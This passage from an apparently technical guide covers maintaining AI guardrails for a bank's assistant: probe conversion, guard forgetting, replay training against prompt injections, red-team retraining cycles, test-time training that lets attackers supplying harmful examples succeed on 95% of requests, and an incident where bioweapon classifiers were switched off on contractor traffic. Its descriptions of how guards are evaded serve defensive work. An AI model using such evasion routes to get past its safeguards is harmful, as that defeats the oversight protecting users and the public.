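Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the old and new models' activations for sentence i, each with its average subtracted. The converted probe uses the weights R·w. The conversion needs no labelled data from the new model.

Across 30 pairings of six models, the best converted probes kept 94% to 99.5% of a new probe's AUROC above chance (0.5) on three tasks that depend only on the prompt. For example, if a new probe would score 0.90 and a converted one scores 0.88, the converted probe keeps 95% (0.38 / 0.40). Conversion worked much less well for predicting the model's own behaviour. For one type of probe, the AUROC for predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

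Converted probes were also weaker against attackers who adapted. When attackers had 20 queries to revise an attack and the false-positive rate was 1%, a converted probe caught 50% of attacks, while a probe trained on the new model caught 83%. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining where labelled examples still exist. On their four main tasks, a new probe needed about 4 to 57 examples to match a converted one. The bank has kept its confirmed attacks, so it should train a new probe on them.

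### Forgetting in the guard itself

Retraining a guard on new attacks changes the same weights that detect old ones. Suppose the bank's classifier catches 95% of 900 old attacks and 20% of 100 new ones, which is 87.5% overall. After retraining, it catches 88% of the old attacks and 95% of the new ones. The overall rate rises to 88.7%, but the classifier now misses 108 old attacks instead of 45. The engineers would notice this decline only if they measured the detection rate for each group separately.

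HaloGuard 2.0 illustrates this kind of trade-off. Lenin and colleagues found that its first version based its judgments mostly on the request rather than the reply. Given a safe and an unsafe reply to the same request, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. They trained it further on 106,043 corrective replies, then averaged the weights of the original and corrected guards. The average F1 score on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6. The share of harmful replies it missed fell on five of the six but rose from 28.7% to 30.1% on WildGuardTest. False positives on that benchmark fell sharply, so the guard may have become less likely to flag replies in general.

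Averaging the weights kept some of the original guard's strengths but also some of its weaknesses. In an earlier round of training, using the corrected guard alone instead of the averaged guard raised detection from 47.6% to 72.6% for harm that begins partway through a reply, but lowered the mean F1 score from 81.0 to 76.3. A developer can choose a different mix of the two sets of weights, but any mix is a compromise between them.

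A more direct remedy is replay, in which developers mix old examples into each new round of training. *COPA* (2026) describes a version for models that learn to resist one type of prompt injection after another. Each stored attack has a margin, which is low if the model handles the attack unreliably, and the method replays low-margin attacks more often. In the simplest form of this weighting, the chance of choosing an attack is proportional to exp(−margin), so an attack with a margin of 0 would come up about 20 times as often as one with a margin of 3 (e³ ≈ 20).

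The method recalculates all the margins before each new stage, because an attack the model handled easily a month ago may now be a weak point. It also balances the replayed attacks by type so that one large group does not dominate. The bank could apply the same idea to its classifier, and should replay harmless look-alikes too, since a classifier can also start blocking harmless prompts it used to allow.

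*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) shows that forgetting is avoidable in at least some settings. The guardrail detects prompts unlike its training data and updates a low-rank adapter on them. It learned to block new jailbreaks while keeping its performance on familiar data. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* points out that a new kind of harm written in ordinary language may be too similar to the training data to trigger an update.

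Like a chatbot, a guard model can lose its abilities through harmless fine-tuning. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 general instructions from Alpaca. Granite Guardian's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%. They argue that guard models are especially fragile because they store the difference between harmful and harmless text in only a few internal directions.

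The evidence for that explanation is weak. The test had only 20 harmful prompts, of which Granite Guardian refused 17 before tuning and none after. Its outputs after tuning weren't harmful answers either, which suggests that it had stopped working properly as a guard rather than learned to approve harmful content. The measured distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was also exactly zero, which a numerical error could produce. Alpaca is also an odd choice of training data for a classifier, and a bank that tunes its guard on labelled bank conversations might see a smaller effect.

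Hossain and colleagues propose a training penalty for moving activations along the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts. With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts (75%). A simpler precaution is to run the guard's regression suite after every round of tuning, including rounds unrelated to safety.

### An update procedure

The bank can use the same procedure for any change to the model, adapter, system prompt or tools:

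1. The engineers record which versions belong together: the model, adapter, system prompt, tools, guardrail, thresholds and test set. Nobody can then release a new model with an old threshold by mistake.
2. They rerun the regression suite on the new assistant, with the guardrail on and with it off. The run without the guardrail reveals a loss of refusals that the guardrail might otherwise hide.
3. The red team runs fresh attacks against the complete system. It covers every new tool, language and file type, and gives the attacker model enough attempts to adapt.
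4. The engineers fix what failed. They might reset a threshold, retrain a probe or classifier with replayed data, or edit a rule.
5. They run the old and new guardrails in parallel on real traffic, but only the old one can block anything.
6. The risk manager approves the release for a small share of customers first, or rolls it back. A rollback restores the old model and the old guardrail together.
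7. The engineers remove rules that no longer help.

When the assistant changes too, the parallel run cannot show how the new guardrail handles the new assistant's style, because live traffic contains only the old assistant's replies. The engineers can send copies of real requests to the new assistant and run the new guardrail on its replies, without showing those replies to customers or letting the assistant act through its tools.

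Staff can compare two guardrails by reviewing only the requests that one blocked and the other allowed. Suppose the old guardrail blocks 500 of a million requests, the new one blocks 520, and both block the same 450. Staff then need to read only the 50 requests that the old one alone blocked and the 70 that the new one alone blocked. Those 120 cases are enough to determine which guardrail makes fewer errors among the requests that at least one of them blocked. The third step is still necessary because these cases don't include attacks that both guardrails missed.

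The engineers can find rules that no longer help by switching off one rule at a time and rerunning the tests. Suppose an old pattern filter stops 30 of 1,000 test attacks, but the classifier and permission checks stop all 30 without it. If the filter also wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests, removing it would let through up to 500 more legitimate requests per million. The 30 attacks should stay in the regression suite in case a later classifier misses them. The bank should not remove a permission check just because it rarely blocks anything, since one unauthorised transfer could cost more than years of running the check.

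### Weekly and continuous updates

Some developers now attack and retrain their guards on a fixed schedule. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on the input guard that preceded HaloGuard 2.0, describes a seven-day cycle. For four days, outside red-teamers earn rewards for strong and original attacks on a tool-using agent protected by the guard. The developers then spend three days selecting the successful attacks and retraining the guard. Language models check for harmful text, and exact matching of planted strings detects stolen secrets.

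Lenin and colleagues extended the cycle to cover both guards. If a harmful request got past the input guard, they added the attack to that guard's training data. If the request looked acceptable and only the reply was harmful, they added the attack to the output guard's training data, along with a safe reply to the same request. The pairing trains the guard to recognise the harmful reply instead of blocking the whole subject.

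The developers have not published measurements of the weekly cycle's effect. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists a curve of improvement across versions as future work. HaloGuard 2.0's higher F1 score came from the corrective training, and Lenin and colleagues do not isolate any contribution by the weekly attacks. The weekly schedule also delays fixes. A weakness found on the first day stays open for about a week, and one found on the fourth day stays open for at least three days.

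In *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, presented through SecWest in 2026, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju describes a retraining loop with no fixed schedule. AI agents continuously write new attacks, wrap them in several layers of disguise and send them to the live guard. The team verifies the failures and adds them to the training data, together with legitimate prompts that the guard wrongly blocked. The team releases a retrained guard only if its recall holds and its false positives stay within a set limit. According to the talk's summary, the agents found attacks that the guard had confidently missed and prompts it had needlessly blocked, which ordinary tests had not revealed, but picking out the real false positives from the many machine-generated reports was also a problem. The summary gives no figures.

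The best measurements of such a loop come from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that has used one as its main update process since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports that the system adapted a guard with 1.7 billion parameters to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. The manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. On six of them, the updated guard outperformed unchanged guards with up to 9 billion parameters, and it kept its general ability to screen harmful text. Sangfor built both the system and the tests, so an outside test might show a smaller advantage.

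Sangfor's system also looks for kinds of harm that nobody has reported. It gives each conversation a novelty score, which is the average distance between its embedding and those of the ten most similar training examples:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

Here φ(x) is the embedding of the conversation and x′ is each of the ten examples. The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data. Even if live traffic resembled the training data exactly, about 10,000 of every million conversations would score above that cutoff, far too many for staff to read. So the system groups similar conversations and reports only groups of at least 30. Staff then decide whether each group is a new threat, a harmless change in how customers write, or noise.

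Once language models confirm a threat, they write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples. The system then adjusts the mix to correct the current guard's errors. For instance, if the guard blocks nearly everything on a new subject, it needs more harmless examples on that subject, because an equal number of each might not correct the bias.

### Models that change while in use

Test-time training violates an update procedure's assumption that the model stays fixed between releases. While handling a request, the model takes a few training steps on the user's prompt or on related examples, answers with the changed weights, and then discards the changes. Even if the bank tests every checkpoint, it may never test the exact model that answers a customer.

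*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) measured the effect with 50 harmful requests. A request counted as successful if any of ten replies to it was harmful. When the models trained only on the user's prompt, the average success rate rose from 4% to 17%, although the prompts contained no special attack. The rate changed little for two larger models, rising from 4% to at most 8% for Llama 3 70B and never exceeding 2% for Qwen3 32B.

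The number of training steps also mattered. Qwen3 8B reached 16% after one step but only 2% after five, so a developer who tested one setting could miss a problem at another. Models overfitted to a single prompt also sometimes wrote meaningless text that ordinary judges marked as harmful. Without a correction for this, the judges overstated the success rate by up to 13 percentage points.

The danger is much greater when users can supply the training examples. An attacker who supplied a few harmful ones succeeded on 95% of requests on average, and the larger models were also vulnerable. If the bank uses test-time training at all, it should not let customers choose what the model trains on.

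Antonelli and colleagues propose that the company offering the service keep a private set of harmful texts and measure the model's perplexity on them before and after each update. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it falls when the model assigns a text a higher probability. If the average loss on these texts dropped from 2.0 to 1.0, perplexity would fall from about 7.4 to 2.7, and the system could reject the fine-tuning request. The detector worked against the attacks in the study, but the researchers do not expect it to stop attackers who adapt to it.

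Guardrails outside the model, such as a separate text classifier or permission check, should be less affected because their own weights or code stay the same when the assistant's weights change. The classifier may still have to handle more harmful replies. An activation probe reads the altered model's activations, so its threshold could be wrong for some requests and right for others. This is an inference from the probe results above, since Antonelli and colleagues did not test probes.

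### Traffic that the guardrail never checked

Even an accurate guardrail cannot protect traffic that bypasses it. Anthropic disclosed such a failure in its August 2026 risk report, quoted at length in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). In May 2025, the company released its first models protected by classifiers that block help with biological weapons. But until April 2026, those classifiers checked none of the exchanges on the platforms that contractors use to give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

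A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no record of the exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have been hired by one of the vendors.

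Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had sent during the period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. A high-risk label means a transcript contains worrying biological content, not that its author intended harm.

This was a failure of coverage, because the classifiers never received the 133 million exchanges. A better classifier would have made no difference, and neither would more red-teaming through the protected route. If a guardrail catches 95% of the attacks it receives but covers only 90% of traffic, it catches about 86% of attacks spread evenly across all routes. It catches none if attackers find the uncovered route and send everything through it.

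The bank can look for such gaps without reading any conversations. If its assistant sends a million replies in a day and the guardrail records 960,000 decisions, 40,000 replies went out unchecked. Each day, the engineers can also send a harmless test message through every route, including those for staff, contractors and software testers, and check that the guardrail blocks it as it should. If someone has a legitimate reason to turn off blocking, the same switch should not turn off the log, and the exception should expire on a set date.
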